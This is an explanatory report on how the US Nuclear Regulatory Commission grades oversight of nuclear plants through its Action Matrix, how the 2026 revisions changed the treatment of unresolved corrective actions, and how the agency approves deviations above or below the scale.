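# When regulators step up oversight of high-hazard firms that have not fixed known problems, and how they step down

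## Graded oversight and the problem of unfinished fixes

Regulators usually use graded oversight for firms whose failures can seriously harm workers and the public. The regulator publishes a scale, called here a graded response, that ties each level of safety performance to a set of regulatory actions. A firm that performs well gets routine inspections, while one that performs badly gets more inspectors, more meetings with senior officials and, in the worst cases, an order to stop operating. If a firm has promised to fix a known problem but has not done so, or has let the fix lapse, the regulator may want heightened oversight, meaning more than the standard scale prescribes for that firm. It will then need a way to decide when to end the heightened oversight.

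The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civil nuclear plants, has worked through this problem publicly and in detail. Since 2000 it has placed each operating reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. It publishes the rules for the table and the letters it sends to individual plants.

### Why the regulator depends on the firm

No inspectorate can watch everything that happens at a nuclear plant. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) that the commission's (NRC's) inspectors spent 411,490 hours on plant inspections in fiscal year 2005, or about 77 hours a week at each plant. That is roughly two people working full time, at a site that runs day and night. So the NRC inspects a small sample of what goes on and requires each operator to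 have its own programmes for finding and fixing faults. A good part of the inspectors' work is checking that those programmes function.

Between 2001 and 2005, NRC inspectors recorded more than 4,000 findings, which are performance failures that the agency rates Green, White, Yellow or Red in rising order of safety significance. About 97 percent were Green. The NRC leaves the repair of Green findings to the plant and checks only a sample of the results from time to time.

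This only works if the firm does what it says it will do. An inspector learns about a pump or a valve from a new fault, but a fault that the firm logged last year, promised to fix and never fixed is evidence about the system the NRC relies on for everything its inspectors never look at.

The NRC's commissioners made much the same distinction when they approved the present system. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2022) records that in 1999 they told staff to make sure the new process could deal with the breakdown of a whole programme, such as the one for corrective actions, and distinguished this from a large number of minor findings. The current manual chapter, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), lists a pattern of failure to deal with earlier significant concerns as an example of unacceptable performance, the level at which the NRC orders a plant to shut down.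 The test at that level is whether the NRC still has reasonable assurance that the operator "can or will" protect the public.

The NRC applies a similar idea when it rates findings. A finding often concerns a condition that lasted only a short time, such as a pump that was out of service for a week. The NRC rates it on the assumption that the underlying cause, if nobody corrects it, will keep producing similar events at the same rate. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic for a fault that the firm repairs promptly, but it is close to accurate when the fix is unfinished.

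Weak corrective action programmes appear to go along with poor safety performance. NRC inspectors told the GAO that when a plant declines, the reason is often an ineffective corrective action programme, human error or complacent management. The GAO's own analysis of 2001 to 2005 also found that the poorer performers tended to have weaknesses in finding and resolving problems. Part of this link may arise because inspectors look harder at plants that are already in trouble and so find more weaknesses there.

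### The working vocabulary

A corrective action is a step a firm has taken, or promised to take, to fix a known safety problem and stop it from recurring. At one plant in the GAO's sample period, a simulated tornado exercise showed that staff could not align an auxiliary water pump quickly enough. The corrective action would have been to change the equipment or the procedure so that they could. The operator failed to correct the condition, and the NRC issued a White finding.

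The corrective action programme is the firm's standing system for logging and ranking problems, assigning repairs and tracking them until they are finished. One of the GAO's examples of a Green finding is a worker failing to wear the proper radiation detector. The NRC relies on the firm's programme to correct such problems.

A causal evaluation is a firm's inquiry into why a problem arose, which it has to know before it can fix the problem for good. After a degraded valve caused a drain line to fail at one plant, the NRC gave the operator time to analyse the root cause, then sent inspectors to review the analysis. The inspectors judged the response adequate and asked for nothing more.

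A self-assessment is a firm's own review of its performance or safety culture. The reviewers may come from outside the group they are reviewing. For instance, an operator could bring in staff from another of its plants to judge whether control-room crews report their own mistakes.

An allegation is a safety concern or claim of wrongdoing that someone, often a worker, brings to the regulator. For example, a technician makes an allegation if she tells an NRC inspector that her supervisor signed off on a pump test that nobody ran.

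Safety culture means the shared values and habits that lead people in an organisation to put safety ahead of competing goals. It is hard to observe directly, so inspectors look for indirect signs. The NRC's possible signs of an unhealthy culture include a high number of allegations, a large backlog of repairs, and staff who are reluctant to raise concerns through the plant's own channels. The last sign relates to whether the plant has a safety-conscious work environment, where staff feel free to raise safety concerns and those concerns are dealt with promptly.

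Exit criteria are the conditions a firm must meet before the regulator returns it to normal oversight. For a plant with a persistent weakness in solving its own problems, one criterion the NRC suggests is that inspectors record fewer findings about this weakness than they did when the NRC raised the issue.

### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of how a regulator should move up and down a scale comes from the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, wanted to get past a quarrel between people who thought that inspectors should punish offenders and people who thought that inspectors should persuade them. They believed that either policy, followed consistently, fails. Punishing first is expensive. It also drags both sides into a legal contest over loopholes, and it insults managers who were trying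 to do the right thing, some of whom then stop trying. Persuading always is an invitation to the minority who will take advantage. They cite the experience of Chester Bowles, who worked in US price control during the Second World War: about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey so long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. (This is one official's estimate, and nobody should lean on the exact numbers.)

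Part of their argument rests on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in a single round by turning on the other, but both do better over time if they cooperate. The firm wants to keep its costs down and the regulator wants compliance. A strategy called tit for tat does well in such games. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, punishes it immediately, and resumes cooperating as soon as the firm complies. A regulator that does this loses only one round to a persistent cheat, and is never the first to turn on a firm that is willing to cooperate.

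The enforcement pyramid turns this into a series of increasingly severe sanctions. In the book's example, the regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, then shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence permanently. The shape is a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. The middle steps matter because an agency whose only sanction is revoking a licence cannot use it against an ordinary offence. The public would not accept it, and firms know this.

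Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin's finding that a rational firm will often delay complying even when compliance is worth its cost, because negotiation postpones the expense and may reduce it. This holds only if delay itself carries no penalty. Under a pyramid, the longer the firm holds out, the further the regulator escalates, and the heavier sanctions and more frequent inspections can cancel whatever the firm gained by waiting.

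Stepping down oversight is as much a part of the theory as stepping it up. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulation that is "contingently ferocious and forgiving", because a firm that reforms but is still treated as before has little reason to maintain its reforms. They also want the regulator to give plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step up.

The book draws on a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. This fits the theory, but the authors concede that the data could not show whether those agencies were any better at reaching their goals.

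A serious criticism, which Etienne made in a 2013 piece for the London School of Economics, is that the theory describes the encounter from the perspective of a regulator who is skilled, resourceful, willing to push and good at using discretion. Many agencies do not fit that description. An inspector who mistakes a stalling firm for a struggling one will stay at the bottom of the pyramid for years, and an inspector with a grudge can escalate for no good reason.

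Defenders answer that critics have taken the diagram too literally. The blog post Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020) treats the pyramid as one way of applying a broader rule of thumb: start with the least intrusive step and escalate only when it fails. Braithwaite, in *responsive regulation*, a later summary on his own website, calls starting low a presumption and gives flexible listening priority over the pyramid. He also insists on involving third parties, because he expects an industry to capture a regulator left alone with it. Involving them partly answers the complaint about seeing everything from the regulator's point of view. The complaint about skill is much less fully answered, since listening flexibly to several parties takes more judgement than following a ladder. A regulator that doubts its own judgement may prefer to write the steps down in advance and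 stick to them.

### Three moves that look alike

When a newspaper reports that a regulator has "stepped up oversight" of a plant, it could mean any of three things.

At the NRC, inspection findings and performance indicators (figures that plants report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns) determine a plant's level of oversight. The GAO describes a plant that received a White finding over its fire procedures while one of its indicators was also White. Under the rules at the time, the two together moved the plant up a level and brought a more intensive inspection. The NRC then judged the corrective actions sufficient and returned the plant to routine inspection.

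Alternatively, the regulator may have given the plant more oversight than its place on the scale prescribes, without changing that place. The NRC calls this an Action Matrix deviation, and can also use one to do less than the plant's column prescribes. According to the NRC, staff should not use a deviation to change a plant's column, because only findings and indicators can do that. A plant in a column for good performers can therefore get much more attention than others in the same column.

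Finally, the regulator may have taken the plant out of the normal assessment system. The NRC has a separate process for reactors that are shut down with serious performance or operational problems, and the ordinary periodic assessments stop while a plant is in it. A shutdown alone does not qualify a plant for this process. In the manual's hypothetical example, Plants B and C both shut down voluntarily to deal with their problems. Plant B stays under the normal system, but Plant C moves to the separate process because it meets the entry conditions, which include a regulatory hold such as an NRC order, and because NRC managers decide the process should apply. The Action Matrix has a column for such plants, but only for illustration, and the NRC cautions that this column does not necessarily represent the worst performance.

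The distinction matters most when the regulator reduces oversight. A plant that went up the scale comes down once inspectors are satisfied about the findings that put it there, while a plant that left the scale answers to a panel that oversees its restart. But if the regulator imposed more oversight than the scale called for, there may be no finding to close, and someone has to work out separately what would end the extra oversight.

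### Rules against discretion

A fixed scale is predictable, because a firm can work out what will happen if its performance slips, and fair in that two firms with the same record get the same treatment. But it responds only to what is measured, and an experienced inspector may sense that a plant is getting worse well before any indicator changes. Inspectors who are free to act on that sense, though, can also be hard on one firm and easy on another for reasons nobody can check.

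The NRC has tried both approaches. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, it began grading all plants every 12 to 24 months on broad areas such as operations and maintenance. After the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its supply of feedwater in 1985, the NRC added a meeting at which senior managers reviewed the plants and put those that worried them on a "watch list". The heads of the NRC's regional offices could override the meeting's decisions. By the NRC's account, being put on the list usually led to a shutdown of one to two years, at a cost of possibly $250 million to $500 million in the dollars of the time, and it hurt the owners on Wall Street.

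Many of those affected thought the process was subjective and unpredictable, and regions treated plants very differently. The GAO, which had examined the system in 1997 and 1998, blamed the inconsistency partly on a lack of specific criteria. It also concluded that the NRC's oversight needed substantial revision before it could serve as an early-warning tool. The second criticism is more damaging because early warning is supposed to be the main benefit of discretion.

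So the NRC changed its oversight process. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, had proposed sorting plants into tiers by objective indicators with fixed thresholds. NRC staff combined this proposal with inspection results, tried the new process at eight sites for six months in 1999, and introduced it at every plant on 2 April 2000. Staff kept some discretion, but in May 2000 the commissioners told them to keep deviations from the Action Matrix to a minimum and to explain the basis for each one to everyone concerned.

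The designers had also decided that they did not need to assess safety culture separately. They reasoned that a plant with a bad culture would keep having problems until these pushed an indicator over its threshold or an inspector found them. In March 2002, a pineapple-sized corrosion cavity was found in the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, and the NRC had to ask how its oversight had missed it. In 2006 the NRC gave safety culture a larger role in the process, despite objections from some in the industry who feared that this would make oversight subjective again.

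The NRC later moved some way towards their view. In 2014 its staff reviewed the formal warnings it gave plants with recurring weaknesses in human performance, problem-solving or the freedom to raise concerns. The reviewers concluded that these warnings had not been a precursor to declining performance and did not justify the resources they took, and the NRC dropped the subjective questions from the procedure. By 2026 the test for a recurring weakness in problem-solving had become numerical and required at least twelve findings of that kind in a year.

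This is compatible with the GAO's result that poorer performers had weaker programmes for fixing problems. The GAO found that the weaknesses and the poor performance occurred together over the same five years, while the NRC's staff asked whether a warning came before the decline. Unfinished fixes could be a bad sign even if, by the time a regulator has found enough of them to act on, the plant's performance may already have declined.

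## How the standard scale works at US nuclear plants

The NRC sets out the Action Matrix in a chapter of its inspection manual. On 14 May 2026 it reissued the chapter with new entry conditions for three of the five columns, and some of the changes favour firms that are slow to fix their problems. The basic structure is older, and the revision left most of it unchanged.

### Two inputs and four colours

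Inspection findings and performance indicators decide a plant's column. NRC staff write the findings, and the firm calculates the indicators and submits them about 21 days after each quarter ends. The NRC sorts both into seven areas called cornerstones, which include security and mitigating systems (the equipment that stops a fault from turning into an accident).

In the NRC's May 2026 text, Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. The October 2024 version called White "low-to-moderate" and Yellow "substantial", so milder wording in a later letter does not by itself mean better performance.

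When one failure produces both a White finding and a White indicator, staff recalculate the indicator without that failure and count the indicator separately only if it is still White.

A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the firm at the exit meeting, which ends an inspection. The NRC may then take months to settle the finding's colour, but the start date stays the same. If the firm appeals against the colour, the finding keeps counting until staff write to say they have changed it. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about firms that gain by dragging out negotiations, but here at least, appealing does not keep a firm in a lower column for longer.

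### The five columns

These are the rules as of May 2026. The table shows what the NRC adds to routine inspections, which continue in the first four columns.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Added inspection | Other regulatory action | Who meets the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Nothing worse than Green, apart from White findings the firm identified itself | None | None | No special meeting |
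| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more other White inputs | Procedure 95001 | None | Branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow input | Procedure 95002 | None | Head of the NRC regional office, or a delegate; possibly the commissioners after three years |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Procedure 95003 | A confirmatory action letter; possibly a formal demand for information or an order | The NRC's executive director for operations, or a delegate; the commissioners, normally within six months |
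| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the firm can or will operate safely | Oversight passes to the separate process for shut-down plants | Shutdown order | Executive director, or a delegate, and the commissioners |

The executive director for operations is the NRC's most senior staff member and reports to the commissioners. A confirmatory action letter records what a firm has committed to do. A plant stays in Column 4 until it meets the conditions in its letter.

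The steps are uneven. In Columns 2 and 3, the matrix prescribes nothing more coercive than inspections and meetings. Orders first appear in Column 4, where only the confirmatory action letter is compulsory. Most of the scale works by getting the attention of more senior people at the NRC and the firm. For example, a firm in Column 2 can hold its meeting by conference call, while a firm in Column 3 should expect a public meeting with the head of the region.

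### What the supplemental inspections test

A supplemental inspection is an extra inspection to check whether the firm has understood and fixed the causes of a significant problem. How deep it goes depends on the procedure, which the table lists by number.

In Column 2, the NRC expects the firm to log the problem in its corrective action programme and work out the cause. If several White inputs fall in the same cornerstone, the firm should also analyse them together. Inspectors then use procedure 95001 to review the firm's evaluation.

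In Column 3, the firm must also assess whether weaknesses in its safety culture caused the problem or contributed significantly to it. Inspectors review the firm's assessment under procedure 95002, and the NRC's regional office makes its own check of how far the problem extends. For example, if one pump has a badly fitted valve, the same crew may have fitted others badly. If the inspectors find a cultural cause that the firm missed, the NRC may ask for an independent safety culture assessment. Assessors can count as independent even if they work for the same firm at another site.

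The region also considers sending an additional team to examine how the plant finds and resolves its problems. It may do this once in the two years after the plant enters Column 3.

When a plant is in Column 4, NRC inspectors follow procedure 95003, which covers the breadth and depth of the plant's failings. The firm now needs a culture assessment by a third party outside its organisation. Inspectors also make their own assessment, unless they have validated the third party's methods and work and can rely on its results. The NRC may start sampling before the firm has finished analysing its problems, because the agency has to decide whether the plant should keep running in the meantime.

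The matrix also lists what the firm should do at each level. If the firm does not do this, the NRC can widen the supplemental inspection to cover the area of concern. Widening the inspection does not count as an Action Matrix deviation, so the region does not need the executive director's approval.

### Open until the inspectors are satisfied

The most important rule for unfinished fixes is that a White, Yellow or Red finding that counts in the matrix keeps counting until the firm satisfies every objective of the supplemental inspection. The plant also has to pass the inspection for the highest column it has reached, even if some of the problems that put it there have since gone away. Suppose a plant has one White finding and then a Yellow one in a later quarter. Passing the 95001 inspection closes the White finding, but the plant stays in Column 3 until it passes the 95002 inspection.

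Until May 2023, when the NRC abolished the minimum, a finding remained an input for at least four quarters, however quickly the firm dealt with it. A finding now remains an input only until the firm passes its inspection, so a firm that passes after five months drops the finding then. This gives firms a better reason to hurry. It also makes findings less likely to overlap, which matters for any rule that counts how many are open at once.

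Indicators need an extra rule because they can improve even if no one has fixed the problem. Many count events over a moving period, so an old event eventually drops out of the calculation. An indicator can also turn Green because the plant has changed its equipment or analysts have revised the risk model behind it.

If an indicator recovers before the supplemental inspection is complete, the NRC opens a "parallel finding" with the indicator's earlier colour. It dates the finding from the first day of the quarter in which the indicator recovered, so that there is no gap. In the manual's example, an indicator turns White in the second quarter and Green in the third, and inspectors finish a successful 95001 inspection in the fourth. The plant stays in Column 2 throughout. Once the NRC has issued the report and a follow-up letter, the plant returns to Column 1, effective from the exit meeting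 in the fourth quarter.

If the inspectors are not satisfied, they write down their concerns, leave the inputs open and schedule another inspection. Failing does not in itself move the plant to a higher column, so a firm could fail a 95001 inspection twice and still be in Column 2, facing the same procedure. The chapter sets no time limit on staying in Column 2. If a plant has been in Column 3 for three years, the NRC's annual letter must discuss why it is still there and how the firm plans to address its problems, and the commissioners may invite the firm to a meeting.

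Another of the manual's examples combines a failed inspection with a recurring problem. A plant has three radiation-exposure events in the first quarter, which turn an indicator White. Two of them drop out of the calculation in the third quarter, so the indicator goes Green and the NRC opens a parallel finding. Two new events occur in the fourth quarter. Inspectors review the original three and decide to keep the parallel finding open. Another event occurs early the next year, and the new events alone are now enough to make the indicator White.

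The plant stays in Column 2. In the 2024 version of this example, the NRC added that one more White input in the same broad area of performance would move the plant to Column 3. The 2026 version omits this because it is no longer true.

The closing rule also has a weakness, because inspectors can meet their objectives before the firm finishes its repairs. The chapter allows for this. If an indicator gets worse after a successful inspection, the region is to ask whether the firm had yet carried out the corrective actions that the inspectors reviewed. If it had not, the region may wait. If it had, the region can look into whether the fix worked, and should consider citing the firm for inadequate corrective action. A closed input therefore shows that inspectors accepted the firm's analysis and plan, but some of the work may remain, and the regulator has to check later whether the firm did it.

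### Two Yellow findings in one quarter

The start-date rule can change a plant's column after the fact. In an NRC example set in 2023, a plant begins the year in Column 3 with one Yellow finding. In the middle of the first quarter, it passes the supplemental inspection and the finding closes. In March, a separate inspection team tells the firm about an apparent violation that might be worse than Green. Near the end of June, the NRC rates the violation Yellow.

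| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Yellow finding | Open, then closed mid-quarter | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Second problem | Presented to the firm in March, unrated | Rated Yellow near the end of June | Open | Open |
| Column before the second rating | 3 | 3 | | |
| Column after the second rating | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Inspectors presented the second problem in March, so it counts from 1 January, when the first finding was still open. Having two Yellow inputs at once meets the condition for Column 4, so the NRC places the plant there from that date. The firm now faces a 95003 inspection, a third-party culture assessment and a meeting with the commissioners.

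The first problem closed around the middle of February and the second surfaced in March, so they were never open on the same day. They overlap in the NRC's count only because it uses whole quarters. If the second team had held its exit meeting in the first week of April, the new finding would have counted from 1 April and the plant would have been in Column 3.

Rating a serious finding takes months. If findings counted only from the date of the rating, a plant's column would depend on how quickly NRC staff finished their analysis, and the firm would have a reason to slow them down. Counting from the exit meeting avoids most of this, though it occasionally gives an arbitrary result near the end of a quarter.

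### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| | October 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Column 2 | One or two White inputs in the same broad area of performance | Any number of White inputs |
| Column 3 | One Yellow input, or three White inputs in the same cornerstone or broad area | One Yellow input |
| Column 4 | One Red input; two or more Yellow inputs; two cornerstones degraded at once; or one cornerstone degraded for more than five quarters in a row, with a further White input | One Red input, or two or more Yellow inputs |
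| White findings the firm identified itself | Counted like any other White finding | Do not count towards any column |

Each broad area, such as reactor safety, is a group of cornerstones. Under the 2024 text, a cornerstone was "degraded" if it had three White inputs or one Yellow.

The NRC has long been moving toward requiring more White inputs before it steps up oversight. In the GAO's example from the early 2000s, two White inputs together were enough to move a plant up a level. By 2024 it took three, and now a plant could have ten and stay in Column 2.

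The 2026 text drops the only rule in the matrix itself that escalated oversight because a fix was late. Under the 2024 text, a plant with one Yellow and one White input moved up to Column 4 if both were still open after more than five quarters, even if nothing new had gone wrong. Under the 2026 text, the same plant would remain in Column 3. The 2026 text also omits the phrase "longstanding issues", which appeared in the 2024 description of Column 4.

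The May 2026 chapter still includes an instruction for regional offices to send a letter announcing Column 4 oversight to a plant in the sixth quarter of a "repetitive degraded cornerstone", but it no longer defines that term or lists it as a reason to place a plant in Column 4. The instruction appears to be left over from the older text.

Firms also benefit because White findings that they identify themselves no longer lead to a supplemental inspection. The NRC still expects the firm to log the fault and evaluate the cause, and inspectors review the evaluation as part of their regular sampling of how the plant handles its problems.

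The same chapter sets stricter repair conditions for an older exemption, which covers old design faults that a firm finds through a voluntary review. The firm has to fix such a fault within a reasonable time, and a fault that the NRC has cited for late or inadequate correction does not qualify. The chapter sets no such conditions for the new exemption for White findings. A firm that finds a problem promptly but repairs it slowly seems to keep the exemption, unless inspectors write a new finding about the delay.

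### A plant with three White findings

Take a plant with three White findings in its mitigating systems. NRC inspectors identified all three, and all three count from the same quarter.

Under the 2024 text, the plant goes to Column 3. Inspectors use procedure 95002, which requires the firm to look for common causes and ask whether its safety culture is to blame. The head of the regional office, or a delegate, meets the firm's senior managers. If the inspectors then close two of the findings but not the third, the plant stays in Column 3 until they close that one too. With only one finding open, however, its mitigating systems no longer count as degraded, so it is not moving toward Column 4. If the firm instead resolves none of the three findings and receives a fourth White input anywhere in the plant, the plant enters Column 4 once this has lasted more than five quarters.

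Under the 2026 text, the plant goes to Column 2 and the inspectors use procedure 95001. The firm should still analyse the three findings together, since they fall in one cornerstone, but the matrix no longer requires it to examine its safety culture. The most senior official it has to meet is a division director. The plant stays in Column 2 even if it receives a fourth White input or goes a sixth quarter without a fix.

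If the firm had identified all three faults itself, it would still have been in Column 3 under the 2024 text, but under the 2026 text it would stay in Column 1 with no supplemental inspection.

A plant that accumulates lesser problems and does not resolve them now goes no higher than Column 2 on the scale, even though its corrective action programme may be failing. The NRC can still add oversight, but staff would have to justify it on grounds other than the plant's column.

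### Why the NRC made the changes

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, Congress told the NRC to identify ways to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump directed the agency in Executive Order 14300 to revise its reactor oversight "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". NRC staff sent the commissioners their proposals two weeks later in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025).

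The staff had reviewed the 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65 percent came to light because something failed, or through inspections that reacted to events, follow-up of the firms' own event reports, or samples taken by the inspectors stationed at the plants. The other 35 percent came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. By the staff's rough estimate, firms had identified about a fifth of the White findings themselves. (It is rough because old inspection reports do not always make clear who deserves the credit.)

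The argument for exempting those findings is that a firm that looks for a hidden fault and reports it should not end up with more oversight than a firm that never looked. The staff hoped the exemption would lead firms to find and repair faults in safety systems before the systems were needed in an emergency. The one disadvantage they listed was that people might think the NRC was treating such findings as less significant.

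The staff justified the change to Column 3 by arguing that a White finding has limited significance and that the matrix should reflect this. They added that no plant had entered Column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015. This is fairly good evidence that the rule rarely mattered, because the four-quarter minimum was in force for most of that time and made White inputs more likely to overlap.

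It is weaker evidence that the rule was useless. Firms knew that a third White input would bring a heavier inspection and a public meeting with the head of the region, and some may have worked harder to avoid a third input as a result. We can't tell from the record whether the rule deterred firms or was unnecessary. If no plant entered Column 3 in this way, the rule caused no 95002 inspections in ten years, so abolishing it saved little inspection effort.

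The staff's argument also leaves out the time-based route into Column 4, which applied to problems that lasted more than five quarters. The staff wrote that the criteria for Column 4 would remain unchanged, and mentioned only Yellow and Red inputs. The commissioners approved the change so that White inputs would no longer add up to Column 3, and their decision did not mention Column 4. But the manual chapter that followed removed the five-quarter rule. The staff's evidence about accumulated White inputs does not settle whether that was wise, because the old rule also applied to a Yellow finding that a firm had failed to resolve.

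Industry had asked for similar changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute sent recommendations to the NRC in October 2024, and the staff found that nearly all of them matched suggestions from their own colleagues. In response, the staff planned, among other things, to review the value of routine inspections and how often NRC teams should examine plants' problem-solving. According to NRC notes of a public meeting in the summer of 2025, an institute task force also supported giving firms credit for the White findings they identify.

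The commissioners approved the changes to the matrix in January 2026. Nieh had called the staff's recommendations sound in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025). In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Marzano thanked the staff for a thoughtful approach but marked his vote sheet both "approved" and "disapproved".

The NRC's decision, *Staff Requirements* (2026), came with conditions. Staff had to define clearly what counts as a White finding that the firm identified. This matters because firms have an interest in claiming credit for finding faults that would soon have become apparent anyway. For the wider review of inspections still to come, the commissioners wanted data showing that the NRC could still catch declining performance as early as possible after any cuts.

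Those cuts followed within months. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's account from April, puts them at about 38 percent of the resources for safety inspections and 50 percent for security inspections. The team inspection of a plant's corrective action programme has also become less frequent. In March 2023 the commissioners refused to let staff hold it every three years instead of every two, but the May 2026 chapter describes it as triennial.

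A pump that fails in service will be noticed even with fewer inspections, and most of the serious findings of the past decade came from events or their follow-up. An unfinished repair is harder to notice because, until the equipment fails again, someone has to check whether the firm did the work.

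## When a regulator may act above the scale

NRC staff may legally provide more oversight than a plant's column calls for if they think the plant needs it. In its manual chapter on the Action Matrix, the NRC notes that nothing in the chapter restricts the agency from doing what it must under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law that gives it authority over civil reactors. The matrix describes what the NRC will normally do at each level of performance, so a firm in Column 1 can still receive an order or a demand for information.

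At the Vermont Yankee plant, for example, the NRC sent the operator, Entergy, a formal demand for information on 1 March 2010, a step that first appears in Column 4 of the matrix. The NRC did not approve a deviation to cover extra oversight of the plant, which had contaminated groundwater, until five weeks later, on 5 April.

The NRC itself set the limits on its staff. In May 2000 the commissioners told staff to keep deviations to a minimum, and in March 2001 the agency added an approval procedure to the chapter.

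### How the NRC approves a deviation

The NRC allows a deviation in "rare instances" when the actions in the plant's column may not be appropriate. The chapter gives only one example, a type of finding that the colour-rating method did not anticipate, so that its colour leads to too much or too little regulatory attention. For other cases, the chapter refers staff to a public list of past deviations. That list shows that the NRC has accepted late or lapsed corrective actions as grounds for a deviation, although the test does not mention them.

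The procedure in the May 2026 chapter runs as follows:

1. The regional office responsible for the plant writes a memo. It has to summarise the firm's performance problems, set out what the matrix requires, propose different actions and give the region's reasons.
2. The region emails the draft to the headquarters branch that runs the assessment programme, which may comment.
3. The head of the region sends the memo to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters, who has to concur.
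4. That office forwards it to the executive director for operations, who has to approve every deviation.
5. The executive director informs the commissioners on approving it, and again at their annual meeting on plant performance. The procedure does not ask them to vote.
6. The NRC writes to the firm and encloses the signed memo. It then publishes both documents, apart from sensitive information.
7. Headquarters and the region work out why the matrix did not fit and whether to change it. They record their conclusions and reasons on a form, and the region should ask for any proposed changes to go to the other regions.

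The memo shows what the scale called for and what the NRC did instead. But the NRC does not require the memo to include the conditions for ending the deviation, and the firm has no formal chance to respond before the executive director decides. The deviation procedure also has no equivalent of the appeal a firm can make against the colour of a finding.

A deviation changes the NRC's actions but not the plant's column, so the column still reflects the plant's findings and indicators. Staff also need a deviation to do less than the scale prescribes, for example if they want neither to assess safety culture at a Column 4 plant themselves nor to validate a third party's assessment.

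### The deviations on the public list

A December 2025 copy of the NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* page has 23 entries, dated August 2002 to February 2015. (ROP stands for reactor oversight process.) The NRC last updated the page in March 2021, so it would not show anything later. Several entries renew or extend an earlier decision, and the table groups these together.

| First approved | Plant | Oversight | Entries | Main reason |
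|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2002 | Oconee | Lowered | 1 | Not public, for privacy |
| Mar 2003 | Indian Point 2 | Raised | 2 | Recovery from long-standing problems |
| Apr 2004 | Cooper | Raised | 1 | Checking commitments in a confirmatory action letter |
| Aug 2004 | Salem and Hope Creek | Raised | 2 | Staff's freedom to raise safety concerns |
| May 2005 | Davis-Besse | Raised | 3 | Return to normal oversight after the separate process for shut-down plants |
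| Oct 2005 | Indian Point | Raised | 4 | Fuel pool and groundwater contamination; unreliable public alert system |
| Dec 2005 | Point Beach | Lowered | 1 | NRC had already inspected the problem |
| Jul 2006 | Waterford 3 | Lowered | 1 | Red and Yellow indicators overstated the risk |
| Nov 2007 | Peach Bottom | Raised | 1 | Inattentive security officers |
| Apr 2010 | Vermont Yankee | Raised | 1 | Groundwater contamination; demand for information |
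| Apr 2010 | San Onofre | Raised | 1 | Long-standing weaknesses in human performance and problem-solving; more allegations |
| Sep 2010 | Browns Ferry | Lowered | 1 | NRC needed more time to inspect |
| Sep 2012 | Seabrook | Raised | 1 | Chemical degradation of concrete |
| Nov 2012 | Palisades | Raised | 1 | Safety culture and technical problems |
| Jan 2013 | Perry | Lowered | 1 | Unresolved problems, but in one area only |
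| Feb 2015 | Monticello | Lowered | 1 | Flooding problem fixed; no sign of wider failings |

Of the 23 entries, 17 record an increase in oversight and six record a reduction. Seven of the 17 were renewals or extensions, so ten were new decisions to do more than the scale required. Thirteen entries date from 2004 to 2007, and none after 2012 records an increase.

The true total is probably 22, because two Davis-Besse entries, dated July 2006 and August 2007, describe the same extension, from August 2006 to July 2007. The January 2009 copy of NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* gives a total of 15 but describes 16, which is consistent with one duplicate. For 2001 to 2005, the table matches an independent count in GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006), which found deviations at six plants, four upwards and two downwards.

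Three of the ten fresh deviations concerned plants recovering from serious problems. At Indian Point 2, Cooper and Davis-Besse, the NRC wanted to see whether improvements would last after the matrix no longer required close attention. After reviewing these deviations, staff changed the chapter so that regions could keep watching such plants without requesting a deviation. The list has no fresh deviation of this kind after 2005.

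Another three concerned how people at the plant worked and dealt with problems. San Onofre most closely matches a firm that leaves its fixes unfinished. Its weaknesses in human performance and problem-solving were long-standing, and allegations had risen significantly. The NRC sent inspectors to check, among other things, that the plant was recording hidden technical faults and reducing its backlog of corrective actions. At Palisades two years later, inspectors had to judge whether the operator was carrying out its plans to strengthen the safety culture, and whether the results would last.

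The review of past deviations worked less well here. The NRC had expected its 2006 safety culture changes to prevent more deviations like the one at Salem and Hope Creek, but deviations at San Onofre and Palisades followed.

The remaining four dealt with problems that the matrix handles poorly. The GAO noted in 2006, for example, that groundwater contamination had turned up in areas the NRC did not fully inspect. At Peach Bottom, the concern was that some guards were not paying attention, and the company agreed to supervise them around the clock.

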